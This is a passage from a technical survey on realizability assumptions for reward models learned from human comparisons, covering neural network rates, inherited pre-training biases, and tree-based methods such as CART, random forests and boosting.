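A network's architecture fixes its layers but not its weights, so the largest model class contains every function that some choice of weights produces. Freezing all the layers of a pre-trained network except the last gives a much smaller class. The frozen layers turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and the analyst fits only a weighted sum of them, called a linear head. The linear theory of Zhu and colleagues concerns this smaller class.

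The remaining class consists of the functions that training reaches from a given starting point. Likelihood arguments rely on the assumption that training finds the best function in the architecture's class. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) consider this assumption unrealistic for networks in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Their own error bound allows the trained network to fall short of the best likelihood, but only by an amount that shrinks as the data grow.

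The answer-length example separates the three classes. Let $t$ be 1 for an essay request and 0 for a factual question, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units express the true reward exactly:

$$r(t,\ell)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-\ell)-\mathrm{ReLU}(\ell-t).$$

Both units output 0 and the reward is 1 if the length suits the prompt; otherwise, one unit outputs 1 and the reward is 0. An architecture with two hidden units therefore satisfies realizability. One hidden unit is too few because, like the length-only class, it can give high reward only to long responses or only to short ones.

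Whether a linear head can express the reward depends on the frozen features. If the features are $t$ and $\ell$, the head is no better than the length-only class. If they are the outputs of the two units, the head can express the reward with a weight of $-1$ on each.

Training can fail even when the architecture is rich enough. Suppose one of the two units starts with weights that make its input negative for all four combinations of prompt and length. Its output and gradient are then zero everywhere, so gradient descent never changes it. The other unit can learn the right length for essays or for factual answers, but not for both. Wide networks have many spare units and seldom get stuck in this way.

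### Smoothness in place of realizability

Nobody can verify that a fixed architecture reproduces people's rewards exactly. Luo and colleagues therefore assume only that the true reward is smooth, and let the network grow with the number of comparisons, $N$. The network's input is $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. The parameter $\beta$ measures smoothness and is unrelated to the penalty in the RLHF objective. At $\beta=1$, the rewards of two inputs differ by at most a constant times the distance between them, and at $\beta=2$ the same holds for the reward's slopes. For example, $1-|t-\ell|$, with $t$ and $\ell$ between 0 and 1, has $\beta=1$ because its slope jumps where $t=\ell$.

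Their decomposition of the loss in likelihood, described earlier, has one term for approximation and one for finite data. Suppose that the width stays fixed and the depth grows in proportion to a number $M$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two terms are at most

$$\underbrace{M^{-2\beta/d}}_{\text{approximation}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{M/\sqrt N}_{\text{finite data}}.$$

A deeper network reduces the first and increases the second. They are equal at $M=N^{d/(2d+4\beta)}$, where both are of order

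$$N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}.$$

Luo and colleagues increase the depth and not the width because the number of weights grows only linearly with depth but quadratically with width.

The same rate bounds the squared error in the rewards if the comparisons connect all the responses well. If only one comparison links a response to the rest, as in the counterexample of Zhu and colleagues, the factor that converts likelihood into reward error grows in proportion to $N$ and cancels the benefit of more data.

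### Clear preferences and regret

An error in the rewards costs nothing if the best response still comes out on top, which is more likely when its lead is large. Luo and colleagues express this in a margin condition. For any alternative response, the share of prompts on which the best response wins with probability at most $\frac12+u$ must be no more than a constant times $u^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. At $\alpha=\frac12$, halving $u$ halves the permitted share of such close calls. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, close calls all but disappear, and as it approaches 0 the condition becomes empty. Under this condition they prove that

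$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \text{constant}\times\big(\text{squared reward error}\big)^{1/(3-2\alpha)}.$$

Without the margin condition, their exponent is $\frac13$. A simpler argument gives a better exponent, $\frac12$, without that condition, because the loss on any prompt is at most the error in one estimated gap. Their theorem therefore improves on the simpler argument only for $\alpha>\frac12$.

A small change to their proof gives the better exponent $1/(2-\alpha)$. For any threshold $\eta$, losses up to $\eta$ can occur only on prompts where the choice is close, so they contribute at most $\eta$ times the share of those prompts. A loss $L$ above $\eta$ is less than $L^2/\eta$, and the average of $L^2$ is at most twice the squared reward error. Choosing $\eta$ to balance the two contributions gives the exponent, which is $\frac12$ without a margin and approaches 1 for very clear preferences.

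### What the rate implies

With ten inputs and $\beta=2$, the rate is slow. With 4,096 inputs, a typical size for a language model's embedding, it is useless:

| | $d=10$ | $d=4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent $\beta/(d+2\beta)$ | $1/7$ | $1/2050$ |
| Extra data to halve the squared reward error | 128 times | about $10^{617}$ times |
| Extra data to halve the regret, without a margin condition | 16,384 times | about $10^{1234}$ times |

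The table leaves out logarithmic factors. The full bound on the reward error contains a factor $(\log N)^2$, so with ten inputs the bound rises until $N$ reaches about 1.2 million and then falls. The theorem also uses an impractically large network. For ten inputs, $\beta=2$ and 16,384 comparisons, its formulas give 48,384 layers, each about a million units wide.

Luo and colleagues also trained networks of ordinary size on simulated comparisons. The state had ten coordinates, and the two actions had opposite rewards given by a sine function of the state. They used 16,384 comparisons for training, 8,192 for validation and 16,384 for testing, and repeated each run 50 times. The networks had 3 to 13 layers with widths from 4 to 4,096. Regret fell and then rose with network size, as the decomposition predicts. But many sizes came close to the lowest regret, so an analyst would not need to know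 $\beta$ to choose a good one.

A second experiment made between 10% and 80% of the training comparisons ambiguous by redrawing their choice probabilities from the range 0.4 to 0.6. Regret rose with the share of ambiguous comparisons. Both experiments used a reward that was smooth by construction, so they test the theory's predictions for smooth rewards but give no evidence that human preferences are smooth.

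### Q-functions and low-dimensional data

In *Neural Network Approximation for Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Jiao and colleagues obtain the same exponent for networks that represent Q-functions, when $\beta\ge1$. They use a fixed dataset of states, actions and observed rewards. Their method considers every Q-function that nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data and picks the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the recorded behaviour.

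Wu and colleagues' version of Bellman completeness requires the backup of every network in the class to be a smooth function, which some larger network can approximate. This is easier to satisfy than requiring the backup to be in the network class itself, but they note that smooth value functions may not guarantee this condition. Their bound also has a term that depends on how large a violation of the Bellman equation the method allows, and more data alone does not remove it.

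Wu and colleagues then show why a large $d$ need not make the rate slow. The number of inputs matters because approximating a smooth function means dividing the space into small cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. But only the cells that contain data count. If the data lie along a curve, halving the size of the cells doubles the number that contain data, however many coordinates the surrounding space has. If they lie on a surface, the number quadruples. The Minkowski dimension measures how quickly this number grows as the cells shrink, and Wu and colleagues prove that a multiple of it can replace $d$ in the exponent. If that multiple were 10 for a 4,096-dimensional embedding, the exponent would be $1/7$ again.

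The evidence cited for low intrinsic dimension comes from image collections such as ImageNet, and text embeddings may differ. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the region where the data lie, and in RLHF a policy trained to maximise a reward model may produce text outside that region.

A simple target function would also help. Wu and colleagues prove that if the function is built from parts that each depend on only a few combinations of the inputs, the number of combinations per part replaces $d$. In the answer-length example, the reward depends only on $t$ and $\ell$. If both are weighted sums of the embedding's coordinates, the exponent is $1/4$ for an embedding of any size, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Human preferences about whole conversations may or may not have this structure.

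### Realizability for very wide networks

Other theorems keep realizability but define the class through a network's random starting weights. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, study an algorithm that alternates between collecting comparisons, fitting a reward and improving a policy. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, and training adjusts only the weights going into these units. Their "neural realizability" assumption says that the true reward has the form

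$$r(s,a)=h_0(s,a)+\int \mathbf 1\{\phi(s,a)\cdot\mu>0\}\;\phi(s,a)\cdot\nu(\mu)\;dp(\mu).$$

Here $h_0$ is the network before training, $\phi(s,a)$ is its input, and $\mu$ ranges over the random starting weights, which have density $p$. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when a unit with those weights is active and 0 otherwise. The function $\nu$ describes how far training moves the weights, and its size cannot exceed a fixed limit.

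The formula treats the network as infinitely wide and fixes each unit's activation pattern at initialization. This makes the reward linear in $\nu$, so the assumption is linear realizability with infinitely many random features. Unlike the networks used in practice, this class doesn't learn new features from the data.

For a network of finite width $m$, the bound on the policy's loss includes an approximation term of order $m^{-1/16}$, so halving this term takes a network 65,536 times as wide. Other terms grow with $m$, so a wider network needs more data. The theorem does not require realizability for the Q-function, but it adds a term for the best network's error in fitting the Q-functions on the states that an optimal policy visits. Collecting more data does not remove this term. The experiments test only the linear version of the algorithm, on a task with 22 states, 5 actions and a separate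 feature for each of the 110 state-action pairs.

### Bounds that an analyst can compute

Covering numbers and coverage coefficients are hard to calculate for a real network. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to replace them with quantities that an analyst can compute from the data and the fitted network. For each comparison, they take the gradient of the difference between the two rewards with respect to the network's weights. This gradient shows which combinations of weights the comparison gives information about. If $g_i$ is the gradient for comparison $i$, the average

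$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top$$

describes what all $n$ comparisons reveal together, and its smallest eigenvalue measures how well they determine the least certain combination of weights.

If this eigenvalue is positive and the network satisfies several smoothness conditions, the error in the weights is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is now the number of weights. This improves on the nonlinear bound of Zhu and colleagues, which doesn't shrink to zero. The theorem has two versions, one with $\Sigma$ evaluated at the true weights and one with it evaluated at the fitted weights, which are known.

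Chen and colleagues say their analysis does not restrict the complexity of the class, but they still assume that the class contains the true weights. Their bound also gives no guarantee when the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ is zero. This always happens when there are more weights than comparisons, because each comparison raises the rank of $\Sigma$ by at most one. The theorem would therefore need at least 6 billion comparisons for a reward model with 6 billion weights.

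Fully trained ReLU networks of any size have the same problem. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weight on its output leaves the function unchanged, so no comparison can determine how scale is divided between those weights. In the two-unit network above, for example, the data can determine the reward function completely while $\Sigma$ still has a zero eigenvalue.

For small networks, the smallest eigenvalue may be a good guide to which comparisons to collect. Chen and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a reward network of 84 weights. After 100 initial comparisons, the network ranked 73% of 10,000 pairs correctly. Adding 50 more chosen at random raised this to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%. According to the paper, it is still unknown whether any useful bound holds when the true weights are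 outside the class.

### What pre-training changes

Sun and colleagues note that estimating a separate score for each of $N$ responses would take on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, but a preference data set typically has only $N/2$. Responses therefore have to share features, which pre-training supplies from large amounts of text before any responses are compared.

Training a reward network on top of a fixed embedding adds an assumption about the embedding. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network can learn the choice probabilities, but they assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding. If a correct answer and a subtly wrong one have the same embedding, any network on top of it will give both the same reward. A linear head requires the stronger assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's features.

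In return, a linear head needs far fewer labels. Suppose, as a rough guide, that the squared error from finite data equals the number of weights divided by the number of comparisons. Compare a head with 50 weights, whose best fit still has a squared error of 0.01, with a class of 5,000 weights that contains the true reward:

| Comparisons | 50 weights, truth outside the class | 5,000 weights, truth inside |
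|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 0.0115 | 0.15 |
| 495,000 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 5,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.001 |

With 33,000 comparisons, the smaller class, which violates realizability, has less than a tenth of the larger class's error. The larger class does better only beyond 495,000 comparisons, and from then on almost all of the smaller class's error is error that more labels cannot reduce.

The theorems in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) assume linear rewards. Latham and Moharrami caution that even on features from a neural encoder, "a fitted linear head does not by itself establish realizability".

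In their application, they maximise one group's reward while guaranteeing another group a minimum average reward, and they calculate a safety margin from the statistical error in the fitted rewards. If the second group's true reward is not linear in the features, that margin is too small, and the group may receive less than the guaranteed minimum.

Fine-tuning the earlier layers as well can lower the floor. In the answer-length example, it could turn the features $t$ and $\ell$ into the two ReLU units that the reward needs. But the error bounds for linear models then no longer apply automatically, as Latham and Moharrami also point out. Low-rank adaptation, a popular compromise, restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices. This gives a class larger than that of a linear head and smaller than that of the full architecture. None of these choices helps if people's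 preferences form cycles, since no reward function fits them.

### Errors inherited from the base model

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the choice of pre-trained network affects the reward function learned from comparisons. It would have no effect if the comparisons determined the reward function completely. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pre-trained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

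The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons like those in the training data. The standard deviation of their accuracy was below one percentage point on the two tasks with preference data (summaries and helpful dialogue). Their scores differed much more on responses that one of them had rated best in a set. Models with the same pre-training as that one scored the response more highly than models with different pre-training did. Given 16 responses, two models with different pre-training gave their highest scores to different ones more than half the time. The gap between models with different pre-training did not disappear at larger sizes, and training a policy against one of the reward models widened it.

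Analysts who measure uncertainty by fine-tuning one base model several times and checking whether the results agree would miss the errors that come from the base model. Combining reward models with different pre-training worked better in the experiments than combining models with the same pre-training, but all the models in a group still sometimes made the same mistake, such as overrating formulaic answers. Eisenstein and colleagues add that pessimistic methods like that of Zhu and colleagues account for the finite sample of comparisons but not for uncertainty about the features that pre-training provides.

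*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports lasting differences between model families. The study used ten leading reward models to score single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

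The researchers then trained their own reward models from both bases, using low-rank adaptation with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with different amounts of data, largely removing the gap took around 100,000 comparisons or more. Models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. Another team's reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and may also preserve its biases.

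The difference between Llama and Gemma narrows with more data. Approximation error does not shrink with more data, which suggests that much of the difference comes from where training starts, and less from what each architecture can represent. These experiments compare rankings of words rather than measure errors against a known true reward, so they cannot show which base model is closer to people's values.

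Some errors are common to many reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong ones and found that biases related to length, flattery of the user and overconfidence persisted despite earlier efforts to remove them. They reduced some of these biases with a linear correction to the model's internal features, using few labelled examples and without making the rewards worse in other respects. In those cases, the features already contained the information needed to avoid the bias, but the trained model used them badly. Biases that resist a linear correction are more likely to reflect a real limit of the features, although they may also come from the labels if the people who compared the responses shared those biases.

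## How random forests and other tree models fit the assumption

The workshop version of Li and colleagues' paper names a random forest as an alternative to a neural network. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian note in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) that forests and related models can outperform deep networks on moderately sized tables of data. But even when a class of trees contains the true reward, the usual algorithm for growing trees can fail to find it.

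### Trees, forests and boosting

A regression tree predicts a target number from a list of features. The standard algorithm, CART (short for classification and regression trees), starts with all the data in one group. It splits the group in two with a question about one feature. Among all features and thresholds, it picks the split that most reduces the variance of the target. If a split divides group $A$ into $A_L$ and $A_R$, the reduction is

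$$\mathrm{Var}(A)-\frac{|A_L|}{|A|}\,\mathrm{Var}(A_L)-\frac{|A_R|}{|A|}\,\mathrm{Var}(A_R).$$

The algorithm then splits each new group in the same way until a stopping rule applies. The final groups are the leaves, and the tree predicts the average target in each leaf. With $L$ leaves $C_1,\dots,C_L$ and averages $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_L$, the fitted function is

$$g(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mu_j\,\mathbf 1\{x\in C_j\}.$$

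Each split in a tree tests a single feature, so every leaf covers a box in feature space. The function is piecewise constant, flat inside each box with jumps at the edges.

A random forest averages many such trees. Each tree uses its own random sample of the data, and each split considers only a random selection of the features. The average is still piecewise constant but has smaller pieces. For example, if one tree splits a feature at 0.4 and another at 0.6, their average has three pieces. Gradient boosting, the other popular method, adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the remaining errors, and the resulting sum is also piecewise constant.

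### How many leaves a reward needs

Trees can represent some rewards exactly. A penalty for flying below an altitude of 50 takes one split, whereas a ReLU network can only approximate the jump because its output is continuous. One ReLU unit can reproduce the reward $r(x)=x$ on $[0,1]$, but a tree can only approximate it with a step function. With $L$ equal leaves, the largest error is $1/(2L)$. Unequal leaves give a larger error because at least one is wider than $1/L$.

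The number of leaves a tree needs grows exponentially with the number of features that matter. Suppose the reward is the average of $d$ features, each between 0 and 1. Each leaf predicts a single value for a box of feature space, and the reward varies within that box by the box's average side length. For an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the average side can be at most $2\varepsilon$, so the volume of the box is at most $(2\varepsilon)^d$. The tree therefore needs at least $(1/(2\varepsilon))^d$ leaves. For an error of 0.05, that is 10 leaves with one feature and 10 billion with ten.

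Averaging trees can avoid this growth. Ten trees with ten leaves each, one tree per feature, achieve the same error with 100 leaves in total. Random forest training does not aim for this solution, because it fits every tree to the whole reward. Boosting is better suited to finding it, because each tree only has to capture part of the reward.

In principle, a class of small trees is also easy to learn from few comparisons. For trees with 20 leaves on 2,048 features, with 20 possible thresholds per feature and 21 possible values per leaf, the logarithm of the number of trees is at most about 320. After 33,000 comparisons, the finite-class bound on the typical error in choice probability is 0.14, compared with 0.86 for the linear class with 4,000 features. But the bound assumes that the analyst finds the tree with the highest likelihood, and searching all these trees is infeasible.

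### What greedy growth misses

CART is greedy: it picks the best next split regardless of what later splits could achieve. This is a problem in the answer-length example. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of short and long responses to factual questions and essay requests. A tree with four leaves, one for each combination, represents the reward exactly. Over all the data, the reward has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. A split by length puts good factual answers and bad essays in one group, and bad factual answers and good essays in the other, so the average and variance in each group stay the same. A split by type of prompt doesn't reduce the variance either. If the stopping rule requires each split to reduce the variance, the tree stops before its first split and gives every response a reward of 0.5.

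This tree predicts people's choices no better than a coin flip. The length-only class also does no better, because it lacks the true reward. The tree class contains the true reward, but the greedy algorithm doesn't find it. Theorems about maximum likelihood start from the inequality $L(\hat r)\ge L(r^*)$, which holds when $\hat r$ exactly maximises the likelihood over a class containing $r^*$, but can fail when $\hat r$ is a greedy tree.

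Unbalanced data would help. If 60% of the prompts were factual questions, short responses would have an average reward of 0.6 and long ones 0.4. A split by length would reduce the variance from 0.25 to 0.24, and splitting each group by type of prompt would then capture the full pattern.

Random splits can also help. If the tree has to split anyway, it may pick length or type of prompt by chance, and splitting next on the other feature then removes all the remaining variance. Five random splits in a row include at least one of the two relevant features 78% of the time when there are ten binary features, but only 1% of the time when there are 1,000.

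Tan and colleagues prove how serious this is for independent features that take two values with equal probability. When the target is the product of two features coded as $\pm1$, which is the answer-length pattern, the chance that a greedy tree ever splits on either of them on the way to a given input is at most

$$\frac{2(\log_2 n+2)}{d-1}$$

for $n$ observations and $d$ features. With 33,000 observations and 1,001 features, this is 3.4%. The tree's mean squared error is therefore at least 96.6% of the error from ignoring the features altogether. Even with 280 trillion observations, the bound is still 90%. It holds without any noise in the target, and Tan and colleagues prove a similar one for forests. An exact search over trees would need a number of observations that grows only with the logarithm of $d$.

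They also describe which targets greedy trees can learn. When the target is written as a sum of products of features, greedy growth succeeds if the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature, barring unlucky coincidences among the coefficients. A general preference for long answers would satisfy this condition, because the tree could find length first and then its interaction with prompt type. But if that preference has a small coefficient $\alpha$, the tree needs at least on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ observations, up to the exponential limit.

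Very wide two-layer neural networks trained with tiny steps on one example at a time also fail when the condition does not hold. But Tan and colleagues cite a result that networks trained in a more ordinary way, on small batches, learn the product of two features from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$. An analyst who suspects the interaction can give a tree a feature that records whether the length suits the prompt, and the tree can then find the reward with a single split.

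### What consistency theorems assume

A method is consistent if its error goes to zero as the data grow. Scornet, Biau and Vert (2014), in *Consistency of Random Forests*, gave the first such proof for a forest close to Leo Breiman's original algorithm of 2001. They assume that the target has the form

$$Y=\sum_{j=1}^{p}m_j\big(X^{(j)}\big)+\text{noise},$$

where each $m_j$ is a continuous function of one feature, the $p$ features are uniformly distributed on $[0,1]^p$, and the noise is Gaussian and independent of the features. If each tree uses $a$ data points and has $t$ leaves, both numbers must grow without limit, but the leaves must grow slowly enough that $t(\log a)^9/a$ goes to zero. Under these conditions, the forest's mean squared error goes to zero.

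The theorem gives no rate. With a million data points, $(\log a)^9$ is about 18 billion, so the growth condition offers no practical guidance on the number of leaves. For bounded noise, the exponent drops from 9 to 1. Scornet and colleagues also cover fully grown trees, with one data point per leaf, but they need a further assumption about how the noise affects which points share a leaf, and they do not know whether it holds in general.

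The sum has no interaction terms, so the theorem does not cover the answer-length reward. *Consistency of Random Forest Type Algorithms under a Probabilistic Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023) lists later results, including one that allows interactions if the target satisfies a condition called sufficient impurity decrease. This condition requires that in every box where the target varies, some single split removes at least a fixed share of the variance. The answer-length reward on balanced data violates the condition at the first split. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) also illustrates a distribution for which greedy forests are inconsistent.

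### Fitting trees to comparisons

Comparisons add another difficulty, because they don't supply a target number for each response. A neural network can be trained with the gradient of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, but a tree's thresholds have no useful gradient. A small change in a threshold usually moves no data point to another leaf, so the likelihood stays the same. When a point does cross, the likelihood jumps. Choosing the splits is the hard part, because a tree with fixed splits is a linear class with one indicator feature per leaf, which is easy to fit.

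Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, replaced the intractable joint search with a series of simpler steps. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, refined their method into four stages:

1. Give each trajectory $i$ a score $g_i$ by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, without looking at its features, and rescale the scores.
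2. Turn the scores into a reward for each leaf. If trajectory $i$ has $T_i$ steps and spends $n_{il}$ of them in leaf $l$, the reward is
$$r_l=\frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,g_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}}.$$
3. Grow the tree one split at a time, choosing either the split that most reduces variance or the one that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong.
4. Prune the tree by merging leaves, with a small penalty per leaf.

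The second stage spreads a trajectory's score evenly over its steps, which can distort the reward even when the splits are right. Suppose one trajectory has a score of 10 and spends eight steps in leaf A and two in leaf B, while another has a score of 0 and spends two steps in A and eight in B. The formula gives rewards of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the predicted totals are 6.8 and 3.2. Rewards of $4/3$ for A and $-1/3$ for B would have reproduced the scores exactly. Bewley and Lecue chose the even spread because the alternatives they tried were more sensitive to small changes in the data.

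Bewley and colleagues tested their method on three simulated aircraft tasks with 30 features. A known reward function generated 1,000 comparisons over 200 trajectories, without noise. The table gives the median regret over ten runs, on a scale where 0 means planning as well as with the true reward and 1 means doing no better than a random policy:

| Task | True reward | Network | Tree, splits by wrong comparisons | Tree, splits by variance |
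|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow another aircraft | Linear in three features | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase another aircraft | Four features, one jump | $-0.030$ | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | Eleven linear terms, four jumps | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The trees had about 20 leaves. They lagged furthest behind the network on the task with a linear reward, which a tree can only approximate in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes less linear, but three tasks are too few to establish this. On the first and last tasks, the trees with the better splitting rule predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks but led to worse policies. Performance held up well with a quarter of the data, and also with up to about 20% of the comparisons wrong.

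The main attraction of these trees is that people can read them. One tree for the chase task had 17 leaves and correctly gave low rewards below the safe altitude of 50. But its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so it missed the ideal distance of 20 from the other aircraft. An analyst can find such an error by reading the tree, whereas finding it in a neural network is much harder.

The first stage does not transfer directly to text, because each response in a preference data set usually appears in only one comparison. Maximum likelihood would then raise the winner's score without limit.

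### Boosted trees on language-model embeddings

In their 2024 paper on Bradley–Terry models, Sun and colleagues trained LightGBM, a boosting program, to predict from a text response's embedding whether the response won or lost its comparison. They used the log-odds of winning as the reward. Their Bradley–Terry model required a network that processes both responses in a pair. Boosting could in principle fit the Bradley–Terry likelihood too, because it needs only the derivative with respect to each response's score, not with respect to the trees' split thresholds.

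With win-or-lose labels, the class has to contain the log-odds of beating a typical opponent instead of the reward. If all responses to a prompt face the same mix of opponents, the log-odds and the reward rank them in the same order, but the gaps between responses can differ. In the answer-length example, if every comparison pairs a short response with a long one, the better response wins 73% of the time and the worse one 27%. Their log-odds are 1 and $-1$, a gap of 2, although the true gap is 1. If each response's length is instead drawn independently, with short and long equally likely, the gap is 0.94. The size of the gap doesn't affect which of several responses is picked as best, but it matters in the penalised objective, where doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

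Sun and colleagues tested the reward models by using each one to pick the best of 500 responses to each prompt. A stronger reward model provided the training labels and scored the chosen responses. Across three language models, with and without fine-tuning, classifiers based on boosted trees or small networks generally did better than Bradley–Terry networks, although the Bradley–Terry networks did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance also fell less as label errors became more common.

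In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared the time needed to train reward models on fixed embeddings with the time needed to fine-tune a language model as the reward model. With fixed embeddings, training on 10,000 samples and evaluating on 4,000 took 8 seconds for LightGBM and 28 seconds for a small network on a CPU. Fine-tuning took 879 seconds for GPT-2 and 4,755 seconds for the larger Gemma 2B on a GPU. Reward models on fixed embeddings consistently beat those based on GPT-2. They matched those based on Gemma 2B on harmlessness data, and matched or beat them when labels were few or noisy. They fell behind on helpfulness data because fine-tuned Gemma gained more from additional and better labels, as one would expect if fixed embeddings leave an approximation error.

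How well a tree fits also depends on how the embedding encodes information. If a single coordinate measures politeness, one split can separate polite answers from rude ones. If politeness is a weighted sum of hundreds of coordinates, a linear head can still represent it exactly, but a tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with many small boxes.

### Fitted Q-iteration with trees

In 2005, Damien Ernst, Pierre Geurts and Louis Wehenkel used ensembles of trees in fitted Q-iteration, the method of repeated regression described earlier. Trees have an advantage here that Geoffrey Gordon's work of 1995 explains. If the splits stay fixed, each prediction is a weighted average of the targets:

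$$f_k(s,a)=\sum_i w_i(s,a)\Big[r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}f_{k-1}(s_i',a')\Big],\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i w_i(s,a)=1.$$

Suppose we run the method from two starting functions that differ by at most $\Delta$ at any point. In the first round, their targets differ by at most $\gamma\Delta$, and so do the averages of those targets. Each round multiplies the maximum difference by at most $\gamma$, so the method converges to the same function from any start.

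Unlike a tree that averages its targets, linear regression can extrapolate, so its errors can grow with each round of fitting. Suppose that a linear class gives state A the value $w$ and state B the value $2w$, all rewards are zero, and every recorded transition goes from A to B. Each round sets the new $w$ to $2\gamma w$. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, an initial error grows by a factor of 357 in ten rounds. A tree with both states in one leaf would multiply the error by 0.9 in each round.

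If the splits are fixed and every leaf contains data, realizability is enough without Bellman completeness. When $Q^*$ is constant on each leaf, averaging leaves it unchanged, so the method converges to $Q^*$ with unlimited data. Xie and Jiang's pairwise tests rely on the same fact. If $Q^*$ varies by up to $v$ within a leaf, the limit can be off by as much as $v/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times $v$ at $\gamma=0.9$.

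These guarantees no longer hold if the algorithm grows new trees in each round, because the weights then depend on the targets. New trees can put small leaves where the current Q-function varies most, but the estimates may keep changing from round to round. An analyst can restore convergence by growing new trees for the first few rounds and then updating only the leaf values.

### Forests in a dynamic choice model

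Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use forests to recover rewards from records of people's actions. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=z(s,a)\cdot\theta$. Their method estimates two functions:

$$h(s,a)=z(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s',a')\mid s,a\big],\qquad g(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s',a')+g(s',a')\mid s,a\big].$$

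Here $h$ is the discounted total of features the person can expect, and $g$ is the same kind of total for future shocks, where $e(s,a)=0.577-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is the average shock of a chosen action. The probability of each action is then proportional to $\exp\big(h(s,a)\cdot\theta+g(s,a)\big)$, and we estimate the weights $\theta$ by maximum likelihood. The forest only has to represent $h$ and $g$. Li and colleagues, by contrast, use one class for both the reward and the Q-function.

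The method estimates $h$ and $g$ by repeated regression, each time predicting the next step's value from the current state and action. It doesn't need a model of the transitions. After $J$ rounds with $n$ people, the expected error in $h$ is at most

$$\frac{C\,n^{-c}}{1-\gamma}+M\gamma^{J-1},$$

where $M$ bounds the error of the starting guess and $C$ and $c$ depend on the regression method. At $\gamma=0.95$ and the recommended 20 rounds, the second term is still 38% of $M$, so a good starting guess matters.

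The theorem assumes that one backup turns any bounded function into a smooth one and that the regression method can learn every smooth function at the rate $n^{-c}$. For forests, Adusumilli and Eckardt cite a 2012 paper by Gérard Biau, which analyses a simplified forest that does not use the same data to choose splits and to calculate averages. Biau's result therefore does not establish the assumption for the standard greedy forest.

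In simulations, the greedy forest worked well. Adusumilli and Eckardt generated 1,000 data sets in which 3,000 firms decided over two periods whether to enter a market. The model had seven reward weights and five state variables besides each firm's previous decision:

| Method for the value terms | Total squared error in the weights | Seconds per data set |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.067 | 44.7 |
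| Linear function of chosen features | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| Specialised method for this type of model | 0.068 | 0.99 |
| Table with coarse groups of states | 1.109 | 0.94 |

The table of coarse groups is also piecewise constant, but its groups are fixed in advance, while the forest's boxes are learned from the data. The simulated state variables took only six values each, so the test provides little evidence of how well forests approximate smooth functions of continuous variables.

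A correction that makes the estimated weights less sensitive to errors in $h$ and $g$ raised the forest's total error to 0.097. In theory the correction improves the rate of convergence, but here there was little bias to remove, and splitting the data for the correction added variance.

### Predictions outside the data

A tree's outermost leaves extend indefinitely beyond the data. Suppose that people compared answers of up to 500 words and preferred longer ones. A linear reward keeps rising with length, so a policy that maximises it can increase its reward by writing 2,000 words. A tree gives a 2,000-word answer the same reward as every other answer in its last leaf, which might cover all answers over 450 words. A forest's prediction cannot exceed the highest target in its training data.

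This removes the incentive to go ever further from the data, but it doesn't discourage going there. Under the penalised objective, two responses $y$ and $y'$ in the same leaf have the same fitted reward, so

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

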